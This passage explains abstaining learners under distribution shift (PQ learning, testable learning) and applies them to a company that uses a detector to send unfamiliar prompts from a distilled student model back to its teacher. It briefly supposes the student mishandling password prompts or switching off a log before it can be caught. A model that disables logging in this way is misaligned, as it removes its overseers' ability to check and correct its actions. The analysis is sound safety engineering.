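A learner that must answer every input can't avoid the impossibility theorems for domain adaptation. In 2020, Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues proposed *PQ learning*, which allows the learner to abstain. The learner receives labeled inputs from a training distribution P and unlabeled inputs from a deployment distribution Q. Q can be anything, including inputs chosen by an adversary. The learner returns a function h and a set S of inputs on which it will answer. If the correct function f belongs to a known class, then with high probability

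- the chance that an input from Q is in S and h(x) ≠ f(x) is at most ε;
- the chance that an input from P is outside S is at most ε.

The first condition limits wrong answers in deployment, and the second stops the learner from satisfying the first by always abstaining. The learner needs roughly d/ε² examples from each distribution, where d is the VC dimension of the class. If Q is very different from P, the learner may abstain on almost all examples from Q.

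The original algorithm fits a function to the training data, then searches the class for other functions that also fit but disagree with the first on many deployment inputs. It abstains where they disagree. Suppose the class consists of thresholds, and the training inputs all lie either between 0 and 0.4, labeled yes, or between 0.6 and 1, labeled no. Any threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 fits. If many deployment inputs fall in that gap, the learner abstains there. But it answers no at 5, far outside its training range, because every threshold that fits gives that answer. If the class also contained functions that switch back to yes above 1, the learner would have no such reason to answer. Engineers still have to choose the class, and that choice determines which inputs count as unfamiliar.

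Like the earlier guarantees, this one limits only the average error, so it is useful for rare prompts only if ε is very small. If one deployment prompt in 1,000 involves a stray password, ε has to be 0.01 percent to ensure that the learner gets at most a tenth of those prompts wrong. For a class with a VC dimension of only 1,000, that takes on the order of 100 billion examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

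Adam Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Arsen Vasilyan introduced *testable learning with distribution shift* in 2023. The algorithm examines labeled training inputs and unlabeled deployment inputs, then either accepts the deployment distribution as a whole and returns a function, or rejects it. If it accepts, the function's error on the deployment distribution is at most ε, with high probability. If the training and deployment distributions are the same, it must accept with high probability. If they differ, it may reject even when the change is harmless. When no function in the class is exactly right, the error limit also includes a term that depends on λ, the lowest combined error from the domain-adaptation bound.

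The advantage of this approach is that efficient algorithms exist for some classes of functions, such as *halfspaces*, which output yes when a weighted sum of the input's features exceeds a threshold. Klivans and colleagues gave algorithms for halfspaces, intersections of several halfspaces, and decision trees. These algorithms apply when the training inputs follow a bell curve in every direction or are uniformly random bits. For halfspaces, the idea is to check that few deployment inputs fall in the narrow region where the plausible halfspaces disagree.

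PQ learning is computationally harder in general. The original algorithm needs a subroutine that finds the best function for noisy data, which is hard even for halfspaces. In 2021, Adam Kalai and Varun Kanade showed that a weaker subroutine, for data with one-sided noise, is sufficient and necessary. In 2024, Surbhi Goel and colleagues gave efficient PQ algorithms for decision trees and intersections of halfspaces, again assuming well-behaved training distributions. They also made testable learning tolerate moderate shifts. Later work extends testable learning to some neural networks, but none of these results covers a language model trained on business letters.

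### Deferring to the teacher

The company can still have the student abstain on unfamiliar prompts, using a detector to send them to the teacher instead. The detector could be a classifier trained to distinguish new prompts from those in the old logs, or a few extra students that trigger a referral whenever they disagree. On the prompts it refers, the company gets the teacher's behavior without assuming anything about what the student inherited.

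Suppose a prompt costs one cent with the student, five cents with the teacher and a tenth of a cent with the detector. If the detector refers 2 percent of prompts to the teacher after the student has started on them, the average cost is 1 + 0.1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.2 cents. If a new client's files are unfamiliar enough that the detector refers 40 percent, the average rises to 3.1 cents. The company also has to maintain two systems, which removes part of the reason for replacing the teacher. Running three students instead of one to look for disagreement would add two cents to every prompt.

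The remaining risk is from prompts that the detector misses. If it refers 95 percent of password scenarios and the student mishandles 20 percent of the others, the company mishandles 1 percent in total. But the detector and the student may tend to fail on the same prompts. A password in the middle of 50 ordinary invoices is a tiny part of the text, so a detector that scores the whole prompt may score it as familiar, and the student may also treat the password as one more invoice. Checking each document separately would help. The check also has to happen before the student acts, because a referral is too late if the student has already switched off the log.

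The detector depends on the assumption that inputs the student would get wrong look unfamiliar to it. The company can test this assumption by using the scenarios its engineers have written and by having the teacher answer a random sample of the prompts the detector let through. It can also add the teacher's answers on referred prompts to the distillation data and retrain the student, so that fewer prompts need referral. The engineers would then have to repeat their tests, because the retrained student has different weights.
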